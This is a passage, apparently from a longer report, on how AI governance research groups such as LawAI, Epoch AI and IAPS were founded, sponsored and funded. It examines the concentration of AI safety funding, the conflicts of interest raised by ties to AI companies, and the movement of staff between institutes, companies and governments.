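
According to LawAI's *Practical legal analysis for AI policy*, Christoph Winter and Eric Martínez met at Harvard Law School in 2019 and launched the Legal Priorities Project with help from Cullen O'Keefe and Jonas Freund. EA Forum's *Institute for Law and AI* dates the founding to 2020 and traces the idea to an effective altruism group at the law school in 2018. The two founding dates probably mark different steps, since Winter now speaks of "early discussions" in 2019 and the project introduced itself publicly in August 2020.

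The founders wanted to find the legal questions on which more research would do the most good. They published a research agenda in January 2021 and studied subjects including pandemic preparedness and the design of institutions. They came to believe that AI was the most important legal challenge of their time and that too few lawyers studied it rigorously, so they gave up the other subjects and changed the name. These changes came after October 2021, when Winter gave an interview about the project under its old name (listed as further reading in the EA Forum's *Legal Priorities Project*).

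They also changed how they described their purpose. The EA Forum entry presents the research as a way to reduce existential risk and help future generations flourish. LawAI now writes of promoting "security, welfare, and the rule of law", goals that a legislator with no interest in existential risk can accept. The institute still works on very advanced systems. O'Keefe, who led a policy team at OpenAI before he became LawAI's director of research, has written with colleagues on "law-following AI". They propose that developers build AI agents to refuse illegal actions, so that the law would not rely only on punishing someone afterwards.

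Other staff work on laws already under debate. In 2025 Congress considered a moratorium on state AI regulation as part of a large budget bill. LawAI's researchers argued that the proposal raised serious problems under the Senate's Byrd Rule, which limits non-budget provisions in such bills, and briefed congressional staff. In Europe, Winter advised the EU's AI Office on the safety chapter of its code of practice for general-purpose AI. Two former LawAI research scholars joined that office in 2025, and two more had accepted offers for 2026.

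In LawAI's *Annual Report 2025*, Winter reported that the staff had grown from 20 to 28 during the year. Expenses were $5.1 million, of which 71 per cent, or about $3.6 million, went on staff. Applications for its research fellowships rose from 638 to 6,089. LawAI expects to grow by half in each of the next two years, which would give it about 42 staff at the end of 2026 and 63 a year later.

LawAI has kept close ties to universities without depending on one. Winter is an assistant professor at Cambridge, and LawAI is publishing a legal commentary on the EU's AI rules with the university. The institute's board consists of Winter, Martínez, Freund and Robert Trager, who leads the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. Martínez now teaches at the University of Chicago, and Freund works at GovAI. Three of the four were at the institute when it began. Winter is also the institute's director,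 so he sits on the board responsible for supervising him, whereas GovAI's executive director is not on GovAI's board.

LawAI consults for industry, governments and universities. It says that donations help it stay free of commercial and political influence, but in its annual report it thanked its foundation and individual donors without naming them.

### What Rethink Priorities provided

Rethink Priorities had itself begun inside another organisation, Rethink Charity, which incubated it until it was ready to operate independently. In the four years to 2022 it grew from the equivalent of one and a half full-time staff to nearly 50, and its leaders considered operations one of its main strengths. That year it offered operations support to other groups through a Special Projects Program, which combined fiscal sponsorship with help in hiring, finance, events and communications.

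When Rethink Priorities invited new applicants, it explained that it charged a fee and that the founders of a sponsored project kept their "autonomy" and made its decisions. It still influenced which projects existed, because it set out to support those it wanted to see happen. In 2023 it had five full-time staff for this work. They handled contracts for quite unrelated research, as the sponsored projects included Epoch, the AI safety group Apollo Research and the Insect Institute.

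Impala's *Rethink Priorities*, a profile for donors, gives figures for the programme from July 2022:

| Measure | Number |
|---|---|
| Expressions of interest in sponsorship | 71 |
| Projects supported | 12 |
| Hiring rounds completed | 7 |
| Staff who joined the projects | 71 |
| Of these, recruited directly by Rethink Priorities | 42 |
| US and UK visa applications | 20 |
| Projects' direct costs in 2023 | $5.1 million |

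These figures come from Rethink Priorities itself, but they describe a very different kind of host from Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy, because Rethink Priorities employed staff specifically to hire for its projects. These five staff supported $5.1 million of direct costs a year, or about $1 million each.

### Epoch AI's rise

Seven people with training in subjects including machine learning, economics and physics founded Epoch in June 2022. They wanted to forecast when and how AI might transform society. At its launch, Epoch named Rethink Priorities as its fiscal sponsor and said it would work closely with the charity's AI governance team. It also planned to recruit two to four more people that summer, according to Epoch AI's *Announcing Epoch*.

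Open Philanthropy gave Epoch $1.96 million in the month it launched. Having a sponsor let Epoch accept the money and employ people immediately. Its director, Jaime Sevilla, credited the arrangement with saving "hundreds of hours" of operations work and wrote that Epoch could not have managed its recent hiring without it. Rethink Priorities' *Special Projects* quotes his comments to attract other groups, so they are an endorsement rather than an independent assessment.

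The same page now lists Epoch as a "previously sponsored project". Epoch was still under Rethink Priorities in 2023 and described itself as an independent nonprofit by 2026, but its funding page doesn't give the date of the change or the reason. Epoch most likely left because it had grown. In April 2023 Open Philanthropy gave it $6.9 million, more than the direct costs of all of Rethink Priorities' supported projects that year. The grant may have covered several years, but a group with that much money can afford its own administrators.

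By October 2026, Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, had granted Epoch AI $47.8 million, including $22.7 million that month. In the *Epoch Impact Report 2025*, Epoch's leaders had asked for $3 million for a more ambitious version of their 2026 plans. Coefficient Giving's awards make up about 96 per cent of the grants for which Epoch AI's *Funders* lists an amount. That share excludes small gifts and all client payments.

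### FrontierMath and Epoch AI's clients

Epoch AI's hardest problem in staying independent is that it sells some of its work to AI companies that want to do well on its tests. OpenAI paid it to develop FrontierMath, a benchmark (a standard set of test problems) that measures how well AI systems do mathematics. Epoch has also tested models for Google DeepMind and xAI.

Epoch lists these projects and grants connected with FrontierMath:

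| Date | Source of money | Work |
|---|---|---|
| 2024–25 | OpenAI | Developing the benchmark |
| March 2025 | Open Philanthropy | Improvements ($70,000) |
| December 2025 | Schmidt Sciences | Pilot of a set of open problems |
| 2026 | Google DeepMind | Testing its AI co-mathematician |
| 2026 | OpenAI | Audit of the benchmark's data |
| 2026 | OpenAI | Software to verify answers to the open problems |

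The arrangement raises two worries. Epoch might favor a client, for example by choosing problems that suit the client's models or by presenting a result too generously. A company that pays for a benchmark might also obtain the problems or their solutions. If its engineers then trained a model on them, even by accident, the model's score would partly measure memorization and would no longer be comparable with a rival's.

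Epoch AI answers the first worry with its rules for choosing partners. It seeks full editorial independence over anything publishable, prefers work whose results it can release, and tries to charge at least as much as industry consultants so that it doesn't subsidise its clients. It argues that organisations making important decisions about AI can show it which questions matter. It takes no position on whether faster AI progress is good, makes no policy recommendations and does not lobby.

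Editorial independence does not address the second worry. A researcher comparing two scores needs to know, when they are published, which company saw which problems. Epoch rightly promises to disclose both research sponsorship and data access agreements with industry. But its public list omits prices for commercial work and details of what data each client received, and it may leave out engagements worth less than $30,000. Money from Open Philanthropy and Schmidt Sciences has made FrontierMath less dependent on OpenAI, though OpenAI also paid for two of the projects in 2026.

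Epoch also holds semiconductor and AI shares as part of a diversified portfolio. The reasoning is that these shares will gain most if AI advances quickly, which is when the world will most need Epoch's research. This is a sensible hedge for a nonprofit, but it gives Epoch a financial interest in the industry it measures. Investors also use its research, and its clients have included the investment firms Bridgewater and Sequoia. A diversified holding gives Epoch little reason to distort any single estimate, but the financial interest would be easier to judge if Epoch published the size of the holding.

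### IAPS and the charity that created it

IAPS began within Rethink Priorities, which announced the launch in *Introducing the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy*. The institute probably grew out of the charity's AI governance team that had worked with Epoch. Peter Wildeford, an IAPS co-founder, was co-chief executive of Rethink Priorities. When Marcus Davis became sole chief executive, Wildeford stayed at the charity to work on AI and kept a senior post at IAPS, according to Rethink Priorities.

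This made IAPS's relationship with its sponsor closer than GovAI's with Effective Ventures. Wildeford knew both the charity and the subject well, so misunderstandings like those FHI had with its faculty were less likely. But for a time one of the sponsor's two leaders was also a founder of a project the sponsor was supposed to oversee, and other projects competing for its attention might reasonably have wondered how it set priorities.

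IAPS refuses money from for-profit organisations, a stricter rule than Epoch's. Open Philanthropy gave it $2.9 million for salaries, operations and training. The funder's *Institute for AI Policy and Strategy General Support (April 2024)* (2024) records another $828,049. Jenny Marron, who had worked at the National Security Council and the State Department, joined in October 2024 and later became executive director. Wildeford became chief strategy officer, according to IAPS's *The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy Appoints Jenny Marron as Executive Director*.

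The institute concentrates on national security, as CSET does. Its researchers gathered evidence that smugglers were taking large numbers of AI chips into China and proposed ways to verify a chip's location. In its annual review, IAPS (2025) claimed that two bills in Congress, the Chip Security Act and Stop Stealing Our Chips, incorporated its research. It hired ten people that year and chose 29 fellows from more than 5,600 applicants, about 190 per place, which was nearly as many per place as GovAI had.

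Despite this growth, IAPS was still legally part of Rethink Priorities. In April 2026, IAPS's *Governance* page stated that the institute was accountable to the charity's board and supported by its operations department. Staff also received health insurance and leave through the charity, according to its *Benefits and Perks* (2025).

By then IAPS was preparing to leave its sponsor, Rethink Priorities. In a January job advertisement, *Finance Manager* (2026), IAPS said it planned to separate in summer 2026 and expected a budget of about $10 million and around 50 staff by the end of the year. Rethink Priorities had a core budget of $7.5 million for 2026, so its board would soon have been responsible for an institute that spent more than the charity did on its own research. IAPS did not give this as its reason for leaving, but it is a strong one, since a mistake at IAPS could have cost Rethink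 Priorities more than it could easily repay.

It is not clear whether the separation happened on time. In August 2026, IAPS's *Special Projects Manager/(Senior) Associate* (2026) advertised several jobs without mentioning Rethink Priorities. The institute had a new 45-seat office in Washington, and its job offer no longer included the three weeks of organisation-wide holidays in the charity's benefits package. These details suggest that IAPS was by then running more of its own affairs, but they don't prove that it had become a separate charity. IAPS planned to double its fellowship and expand its programmes team from four people to about ten by the end of the year.

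### How a sponsored group leaves

A sponsor can hand over a project only to a body that legally exists. The Safe AI Forum, which started under the research nonprofit FAR.AI in 2023, obtained its own 501(c)(3) status before the two teams began to move its activities, according to *Safe AI Forum Spins Out From FAR.AI* (2025). They announced in May 2025 that the move was complete. Both sides had intended the sponsorship to be temporary from the start.

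IAPS planned two legal entities, one American and one British, so it could hire people and sponsor their visas in both countries. LawAI, which is already independent, is still setting up entities in Britain and the EU because its staff and projects have spread.

A group's own board must take over the legal responsibility that the sponsor's board held. The group can choose people it knows or look for outsiders, as GovAI did in 2024. The Safe AI Forum appointed Adam Gleave, the chief executive of its former host, FAR.AI, and he serves in a personal capacity. He understood the forum's history, but his appointment also maintained its link to FAR.AI.

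**The accounts** require more work than the other steps, judging by how much of the IAPS job concerned them. The finance manager, the institute's first, would choose accounting software and write a chart of accounts, which lists the categories staff use for every payment. The manager would also set rules for who may approve spending, match the books to the bank statements each month, and keep records for two entities in different currencies. Each payment needs the right project and grant code, because otherwise the institute might spend fellowship money on something else and have to repay the donor.

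Outside auditors check all this once a year. Rethink Priorities' auditors listed the recognition and classification of revenue among the matters that needed most attention in its *Audited Financial Statements* (2025). For instance, a charity has to decide in which year to count a three-year grant and which part of it the donor has restricted. The auditors signed their report on the 2024 accounts in August 2025, seven months after the year ended, so some funders of a new charity will probably wait a long time for its first audited figures.

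When an institute leaves its sponsor, its employees have to move to a new employer with its own payroll, insurance and benefits, which can be difficult for people working abroad. During its sponsorship, IAPS could hire in most countries and sponsor both American and British visas, according to *The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) is hiring!*, a 2025 notice. A work visa often ties its holder to one employer, so the new entity may need permission to sponsor visas before those employees can transfer. Staff in countries where it has no entity need another arrangement, such as a payroll company that employs them on its behalf.

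The sponsor transfers **grants and contracts** last because the new charity must exist to receive them. The sponsor must follow the donor's terms when it passes on the money it still holds, and funders may have to agree before the charity can receive later instalments. The charity also needs new agreements with landlords, software suppliers and partner organisations. The group may have two sets of accounts for a while, and Rethink Priorities' finance team was to support IAPS through this period.

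Whether leaving saves money depends on size. Suppose a sponsor charges a share f of a group's annual budget B, and the group would have to spend A on its own administration. Leaving is cheaper when

f × B > A

IAPS offered its finance manager up to $115,000, or 10 per cent more in Washington or San Francisco. A group with a budget of $1.15 million would pay a sponsor the same amount at a fee of 10 per cent, which is within the range that Business Law Today reported. If the group needed three more administrators at the same pay to replace the sponsor, its budget would have to reach $4.6 million before the fee matched their combined salaries. A group with IAPS's planned budget would pay a sponsor $1 million a year at that rate, enough for eight or nine such people. These sums leave out legal fees, audits and the months that directors spend arranging the move, so the budget at which leaving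 a sponsor saves money is higher. They still help to explain why a group might want a sponsor when it has five staff but not when it has 50.

### A sponsor compared with a university

Rethink Priorities let new groups move quickly and gave them administrative staff whose main job was to help them. The founders could also choose their own subjects without convincing a faculty that the work belonged to its discipline. Epoch's mix of economists, physicists and engineers would have fitted badly into most university departments. If a group eventually left, both it and Rethink Priorities could treat the departure as a success.

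The founders gave up a university's reputation and its right to award degrees. This seems to have done little harm to Epoch or IAPS, whose main readers are officials, companies and other AI researchers. The loss matters more in law, where academic journals and professorships carry great weight, which may be why LawAI's leaders have kept their university posts.

A sponsor can also stop sponsoring projects. Rethink Charity, which had incubated Rethink Priorities, decided to close its sponsorship programme in 2022 after restructuring. Its leaders thought other sponsors, such as Rethink Priorities and Effective Ventures, could provide equal or better services at a similar cost. Effective Ventures began shedding its projects less than two years later. A project whose sponsor withdraws can look for another, but it has to move its staff, grants and contracts, perhaps before it is ready to manage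 them itself.

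## Dependence on a few funders and ties to AI companies

A project may find its main funder harder to replace than its sponsor, because there may be no other funder able to take over. In 2025 Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, provided about 70 per cent of the publicly traceable philanthropic money for AI safety. AI companies gave little money directly to outside researchers that year. But a foundation that owns part of OpenAI is becoming a major donor, and researchers often move between the institutes, the companies and government.

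### Who gave the money

The fullest recent list of donors is the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) from Manifund, which runs a platform where donors fund projects in public. The bulletin covers all of AI safety, including technical research and training, and does not separate out governance institutes. The shares below are each amount divided by the year's total.

| Funder | 2025 | Share | Expected in 2026 | Share |
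|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409 million | 72% | $1,000 million | 54% |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | 11% | $200 million | 11% |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | 6% | $64 million | 3% |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | 5% | $100 million | 5% |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | $15 million | 3% | $40 million | 2% |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10 million | 2% | $20 million | 1% |
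| OpenAI Foundation | none | 0% | $250 million | 13% |
| Astralis Foundation | not given | – | $100 million | 5% |
| Lightcone Commons | none | 0% | $45 million | 2% |
| Four smaller funders | $7 million | 1% | $33 million | 2% |

Longview advises wealthy donors on their giving. Macroscopic, a Swiss nonprofit then called the Center for Emerging Risk Research, helped GovAI leave Oxford in 2021. Lightcone Commons pools money from several donors and asks outside evaluators how to divide it.

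Coefficient's share depends on which grants are counted. Manifund counted $324 million from Coefficient's AI fund and $85 million from a fund for catastrophic risks in general. Without the second fund, the share falls to 67 per cent. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports $351 million in 2025 for technical safety, security and building up the field, about double the $168 million of 2024. That figure would make its share 69 per cent. In August 2026 Coefficient committed $352 million to the same kinds of work, slightly more than in all of 2025.

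Economists often measure concentration by squaring each share and adding the results:

H = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

The inverse, 1 ÷ H, is the number of equal-sized funders that would give the same concentration. For 2025 it is about 1.8, so funding was slightly more concentrated than if two donors had each given half. For 2026 it rises to about 3.0, or 2.4 without the OpenAI Foundation, whose figure is the least certain in the table.

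The donors are even less varied than these numbers suggest. Dustin Moskovitz, Coefficient's main funder, is also paying $29 million of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main 2026 round and about $5 million of Lightcone's first round. Jaan Tallinn, who created the Survival and Flourishing Fund's budget, has also pledged $10 million to Lightcone.

The funders of individual groups overlap too. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) lists five principal supporters of FAR.AI, the nonprofit that first hosted the Safe AI Forum: Coefficient (formerly Open Philanthropy), the Survival and Flourishing Fund, Schmidt Sciences, CSET and the AI Safety Fund. Their money comes in part from the same few people. CSET had received more than $100 million from Open Philanthropy. The AI Safety Fund got its money from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Tallinn and Schmidt Sciences,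 according to Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*.

GovAI has become less dependent on one source. By July 2022, Open Philanthropy had given it nearly $3 million, according to the EA Forum's *Centre for the Governance of AI*. The Survival and Flourishing Fund had given more than $600,000 by then, and Effective Altruism Funds more than $170,000. Open Philanthropy had given about four-fifths of the three funders' combined total. GovAI's donors in 2025 also included Longview, but GovAI did not publish how much each gave.

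### What the figures leave out

Manifund's table does not include governments. Britain's AI Security Institute runs a fund of more than £27 million for research on alignment, which means making AI systems do what people intend. The fund's backers include Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and several philanthropic funders, so only part of the money is public. Even the whole fund, spent in a single year, would be less than Longview gave in 2025. In the United States, two federal agencies, DARPA and the National Science Foundation, are offering universities one-year awards of about $1.5 million each. These sums exclude what governments spend on their own AI institutes.

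Company money is also hard to count. The AI Safety Fund began in October 2023 with a little over $10 million and made most of its grants in 2024 and 2025. Even if it had spent the whole amount in 2025, it would have provided less than 2 per cent of that year's total. But the companies also employ their own safety researchers, whose salaries and computing costs do not appear in grant databases. Counting those costs would reduce Coefficient's share but would not give independent institutes another place to apply for funding.

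The table also omits the foundations that support AI Now and DAIR. Their coalition, Humanity AI, plans to spend about $500 million over five years. Adding a fifth of that, about $100 million, for 2026 would lower Coefficient's expected share from 54 to 51 per cent.

Manifund also maintains Trace, a database of more than 4,900 grants, worth $3.5 billion in all, from over 800 funders. *Announcing Trace* explains that the database includes rough estimates for funders that publish no figures because "guesses are more helpful than nothing". Manifund warns on the Trace website that AI assigned most of the subject labels and that some may be wrong.

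Figures for recent years are the least reliable. The recorded 2025 total for Coefficient's catastrophic risk fund fell from $97 million to $85 million over two weeks in autumn 2026, apparently because staff had redated or reclassified grants. A commenter on *Historical EA funding data* (2025) made the same point about the wider effective altruism movement, whose latest figures depend on when each organisation reports. Other errors have less effect. For example, the bulletin counts everything the Survival and Flourishing Fund gave in 2025, while *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* puts the part for AI at 86 per cent. Correcting this would change Coefficient's share by less than one percentage point.

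### New donors in 2025 and 2026

In July 2026, an earlier edition of the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) reported that all the big funders except the OpenAI Foundation had long been in the field. AI's growing prominence had not yet brought in much money from newly interested donors.

A few more funders have appeared since. In September Jan Beckers, a German technology investor, committed €50 million over three to seven years. Astralis, which has British and Swedish branches, pools money from more than a dozen donors and hoped to distribute about $100 million in 2026. Mercor, which sells AI training data, set aside $5 million for safety research. Nvidia promised British researchers computing power it valued at $250 million over five years. The Packard Foundation, an established American donor, has given $450,000 for international dialogues among AI scientists, according to its *SAFE Artificial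 Intelligence Forum Institute*. Apart from those of Astralis and Nvidia, these sums are small compared with Coefficient's billion.

Ordinary donors give far less. In 2025, Longview Philanthropy raised $1.5 million from 2,171 people, an average of about $690 each, for a fund open to any donor, and it is now closing that fund.

The OpenAI Foundation is the most important new funder and the hardest to judge. It is a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, and Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of the company, runs its work on "AI resilience". In June 2026 the foundation announced that it was completing more than $130 million of grants in this area, but by 1 November it had not published a list of recipients. Manifund's estimate of $250 million for the year is based on that announcement and the foundation's wider plans.

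Several institutes have rules against company money that may not cover grants from the OpenAI Foundation, which is legally a nonprofit. IAPS refuses donations from for-profit organisations, and GovAI's published policy is similar. The foundation's wealth still depends on the value of an AI company, so a grantee that argued successfully for costly regulation could make its own funder poorer. GovAI's policy also bars gifts that might compromise its independence, which would be the relevant clause here. Astralis has a stricter rule and accepts nothing from major AI companies or their employees.

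Gifts from AI company employees could become important as the companies' shares gain value. Manifund's table has no separate row for these gifts, and some may already pass through advisers such as Longview, so the table doesn't show their total size.

Coefficient has tried to limit a similar conflict of interest of its own. In October 2026 it announced that when it invests in AI and biosecurity companies, it and Good Ventures will by default give the shares to the Against Malaria Foundation. It aims to keep its policy grants free of any financial interest in the companies that policy would affect. The arrangement applies to investments made through Coefficient, not to Moskovitz's personal stake in Anthropic, which critics of CSET had raised.

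### How a donor can shape research without giving orders

Critics of concentrated funding argue that donors have no need to rewrite reports because they have already influenced who writes them and on what topics. These critics rarely claim that donors change the reports themselves.

Coefficient usually finds its grants through its own research rather than open applications. In September 2026 it also launched Project Tailwind, which invites founders to start AI safety organisations and lists projects Coefficient would like to fund. Awards range from $200,000 to more than $200 million. Founders are not told to choose from the list, but those with equally good ideas that are not on it have a harder time getting funded.

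Donors also affect who enters the field. Coefficient gave BlueDot Impact, a training organisation, $25.6 million over three years. In September 2026 it also handed BlueDot its programme for funding people who want to change careers, so BlueDot now chooses who gets that money. Open Philanthropy's confidence in Jason Matheny was a large part of the case for CSET's founding grant.

The Long-Term Future Fund used to make 100 to 200 grants a year, many to independent researchers. It made 20 in 2025 and closed in August 2026. Its departing managers partly blamed institutional friction over grants to individuals, companies and work close to policy. BlueDot has since made well over 1,000 small grants, so people at the start of their careers may now be better off. But many of them depend indirectly on Coefficient, whereas the Long-Term Future Fund also drew on other donors.

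Donors can also influence what people say in public. The company that organises the Survival and Flourishing Fund's rounds announced in 2026 that it would not recommend work likely to "inflame and coarsen public AI discourse", or deal with people who spread messages advocating violence. In October the fund withdrew a recommended grant over a researcher's public statements, which it called "objectionable, disturbing, and contrary to the values of SFF". Refusing to support calls for violence is easy to defend, but the rule about coarsening debate is much vaguer, and a cautious applicant might soften legitimate criticism to avoid breaking it.

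### What researchers and reporters have found

Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, studied how the AI safety community forms and sustains itself by examining four of its activities: web forums and careers advice, forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions. They concluded that people interested in effective altruism, existential risk and the long-term future had merged into one "epistemic community", a group with shared values and ways of producing knowledge. A student might meet the ideas in a reading group, get careers advice from people who hold them, take a job at an AI company and publish on the community's forums.

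In 2022 the FTX Future Fund helped the community grow by paying for many of its organisations and projects. Ahmed and colleagues argue that this funding strengthened the community's influence on outsiders. The fund collapsed later that year but the community survived, which suggests that it did not depend on one donor alone.

The study describes a single community, and its researchers deliberately left parallel groups, such as academics who work on AI ethics, for others to examine. It therefore can't show whether AI safety is more uniform than other young fields, or whether shared beliefs attracted the donors or came from them. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) draws on the study to warn about intellectual monoculture, heavy reliance on reputation and the policy influence of a small group. It recommends that researchers publish their materials and the results of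 attempts to find flaws in their work, so that outsiders can check claims without trusting the people who made them.

Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* connects the problem to the choice of institutions. By building their own intellectual world, people worried about existential risk escaped some of academia's burdens but may have lost some of its strengths. FHI's quarrels over appointments are an example of the burdens they wanted to escape. But those quarrels also made the institute justify its choices to outsiders on the appointment panels who did not share its assumptions.

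The most detailed figures concern company money in universities. *The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2020) compared technology companies with the tobacco industry. From 1954, tobacco companies funded a research council that later boasted of spending more than $130 million and supporting nearly 2,600 papers. Much of this research was sound, but the council steered money towards the basic biology of cancer and away from research on smoking. Its lawyers also rejected proposals that assumed smoking was dangerous.

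To see how widely technology companies funded academics, the two researchers searched the websites and CVs of computer science professors at Toronto, MIT, Stanford and Berkeley for grants or awards from 14 companies, including Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. They then widened the search to include any past job at one of these companies, or support from one during graduate study. They counted anyone with at least one paper on ethics or fairness since 2015 as working on AI ethics.

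| Professors | Direct company funding | Any financial tie |
|---|---|---|
| All computer science | 77 of 149 (52%) | 125 of 148 (84%) |
| Working on AI | 48 of 83 (58%) | 75 of 85 (88%) |
| With a paper on AI ethics | 19 of 33 (58%) | 32 of 33 (97%) |

These percentages leave out professors whose websites gave too little information. That excluded 16 of the 49 with an ethics paper, so the true share with direct funding could be from 39 to 71 per cent. A single award at any point in a career was enough to count. Professors who wrote on ethics were no more likely to have direct company funding than AI professors in general, so there is no sign in these figures that companies singled them out.

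Abdalla and Abdalla argued that applicants adjust their plans to suit whoever is paying, even when both sides act in good faith. They didn't claim that the companies intended to influence anyone. Historians know what the tobacco companies wanted because lawsuits exposed their internal papers, but no comparable collection exists for technology companies. Abdalla and Abdalla did not test their argument by comparing what funded and unfunded professors wrote. The four universities are also among the richest in the field, so the results may not hold elsewhere.

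The same reasoning applies to a foundation, except that a technology company profits from light regulation, while Moskovitz and Tuna gain nothing comparable from a GovAI report. Their influence would come mainly from their beliefs about which risks matter. That motive is less corrupting, but a donor with a billion dollars to give away can still lead a whole field in the wrong direction if those beliefs are mistaken.

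Press investigations in 2023 extended the argument to Washington. Bordelon's *Politico* report established that Open Philanthropy funded policy fellows and where they worked, but not whether they changed any law. Finding that out would require following particular bills and comparing the offices that had a fellow with similar offices that did not.

### The replies, and how to test them

Defenders of the main donors can point out that nobody else was offering to pay. Dafoe explained in 2018 why few would want to, and new donors were still scarce in July 2026, which supports his explanation. If Open Philanthropy had limited itself to a quarter of each institute's budget, several institutes would probably have stayed tiny or never opened. This is a good defence of the early grants, but it becomes weaker as the field gets richer, because a donor that gives a billion dollars a year can afford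 to help its grantees find other supporters.

Another reply is that the grants are public. Coefficient's database lists what it gave GovAI, and without it the shares above could only be guessed. But the database is incomplete. In November 2026, it was still missing a $160 million grant to an organisation called Resolution, announced in July, and a grant of more than $70 million to Redwood Research, a technical safety group. Abdalla and Abdalla also object to relying on disclosure. They write that in public health it only reveals that a conflict exists, and they would prefer to cut the financial ties.

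Some grantees publicly disagree with their donors. Tallinn's stated priorities include speed limits for AI, veto committees and off-switches. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which he finances, supports GovAI, whose director Ben Garfinkel asked in his latest annual report how decision-makers can ensure that valuable AI systems "are developed quickly and adopted widely". Epoch AI, which receives money from Coefficient, takes no position on whether faster progress is good. The donors evidently tolerate a range of opinion, but nobody can observe its limits because groups with views outside them never received a grant.

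Much of the dispute is about whether groups change their views or subjects to please donors (influence) or donors pick groups that already agree with them (selection). Both leave donors and grantees thinking alike, so the resemblance alone doesn't show which occurred.

One could separate them by following two sets of groups that applied for the same money, some successful and some narrowly rejected. Let Y be the share of a group's publications on the donor's favoured subject. The effect of the grant is then

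(Y after − Y before, for funded groups) − (Y after − Y before, for rejected groups)

If the share rises from 40 to 55 per cent among funded groups and from 40 to 50 per cent among rejected ones, the money might account for five percentage points of the increase, because the rejected groups rose ten points without it. If funded groups started at 60 per cent and stayed there, the donor would have chosen groups that already had that share rather than influenced them.

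Manifund has some of the material for such a study because applicants post their proposals publicly, including rejected ones. A $1 million round it hosted in 2026 funded 33 projects out of 581 applications. That leaves plenty of rejected projects to compare, though many would have closed before anyone could measure what they published. These small grants might also show less influence than a grant that pays for a whole institute.

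CSET's founding donor, which had provided most of its money for years, was missing from its 2025 list of donors. If CSET's subjects and conclusions stay much the same under its new donors, that would suggest its researchers had been writing what they believed. A sharp shift towards the interests of Google.org or the other new donors would suggest the opposite. The comparison would be imperfect, because CSET changed its director and reviewed its strategy at about the same time.

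A donor that funds one school of thought and not another decides which of them officials will hear from in ten years, even if it changes nobody's mind.

### Moves between institutes, companies and government

People carry ideas between organisations as well as money does. Ahmed and colleagues argue that the spread of the community's members across companies, universities and policy groups guarantees it a continuing voice in debates about AI. No one has published a count of such moves for the whole field. The partial counts available measure different things:

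| Group | Number | Tie |
|---|---|---|
| GovAI fellows, a year after finishing | about 60% | Longer-term job in AI governance, in any sector |
| GovAI affiliates and adjunct fellows, autumn 2026 | 4 of 26 | Work at Google DeepMind |
| Former LawAI research scholars, 2025–26 | 4 | Joined the EU's AI Office or accepted an offer there |
| AI ethics professors at four universities, 2020 | 32 of 33 | Past funding or work from a technology company |

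GovAI names the employers its alumni join but doesn't say how many people went to each. Fellows who finished in 2025 took jobs at Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Britain's AI Security Institute, LawAI and the Safe AI Forum, among others. Its research scholars, who stay for a year, left for Microsoft, the AI Security Institute and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank. GovAI has built a database of its former fellows' careers. If it published how many went to companies, governments and nonprofits, outsiders could see whether it mainly trains people who regulate AI companies or people who work for them.

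Some people work in several sectors over their careers. By November 2025, Jade Leung, who wrote GovAI's first Oxford doctorate, was the British prime minister's AI adviser and chief technology officer of the AI Security Institute. That month she spoke at a GovAI event alongside a minister and staff from DeepMind and Anthropic. The Anthropic speaker, Nitarshan Rajkumar, had co-written a GovAI paper published earlier that year.

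Administrators and grantmakers move among the same group of organisations. Abraham Rowe, GovAI's director of operations in 2025, had been chief operating officer of Rethink Priorities. Georg Arndt, its chief of staff, had worked at FHI and then run the Future of Humanity Foundation. Michael Belinsky, who led AI safety grants at Schmidt Sciences, left for the OpenAI Foundation in July 2026. Ajeya Cotra, once on GovAI's advisory board, now advises the Schmidt programme, as does the founder of the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund.

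Ties to AI companies give the institutes knowledge they could not easily get otherwise. Abdalla and Abdalla, who want universities to keep their distance from technology companies, concede that critical research is nearly impossible without access to systems the companies guard as trade secrets. A former employee knows how a safety test works in practice and which promises a company would find hard to keep. The ties also help the institutes recruit, since an ambitious graduate may choose a fellowship partly because it can lead to a job at DeepMind.

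The main danger is that researchers who hope to work at an AI company next year have a reason to go easy on it this year, even if nobody asks them to. GovAI's dispute over Dafoe's post at DeepMind concerned one leader with two jobs. A recusal rule can deal with a case like his, but it can't easily cover a hundred fellows who have not yet applied for a company job. Institutes also lose experienced people because few nonprofits can match an AI company's pay.

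Companies get staff who understand regulation and outside advice on their safety rules, and they can also gain respectability. Some nonprofit members of the Partnership on AI, which Google, Microsoft, Facebook, IBM and Amazon helped to found in 2016, concluded that they had no real power in it and mainly made the companies look legitimate. The human rights group Access Now left after finding no sign that the partnership had changed its corporate members' attitudes. Companies also take a risk, because a recruit from an institute, or a former employee who joins one, may become a well-informed critic.

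Governments have the most to gain because they have so few specialists. GovAI lends them staff, and in 2025 its researchers gave AI companies feedback on their safety frameworks and helped policymakers understand those frameworks. Officials therefore get advice from people who know the frameworks well. But an adviser who has helped improve a company's rules may find it hard to tell a minister that they are inadequate, and a ministry with few experts would struggle to spot the rules' weaknesses itself.
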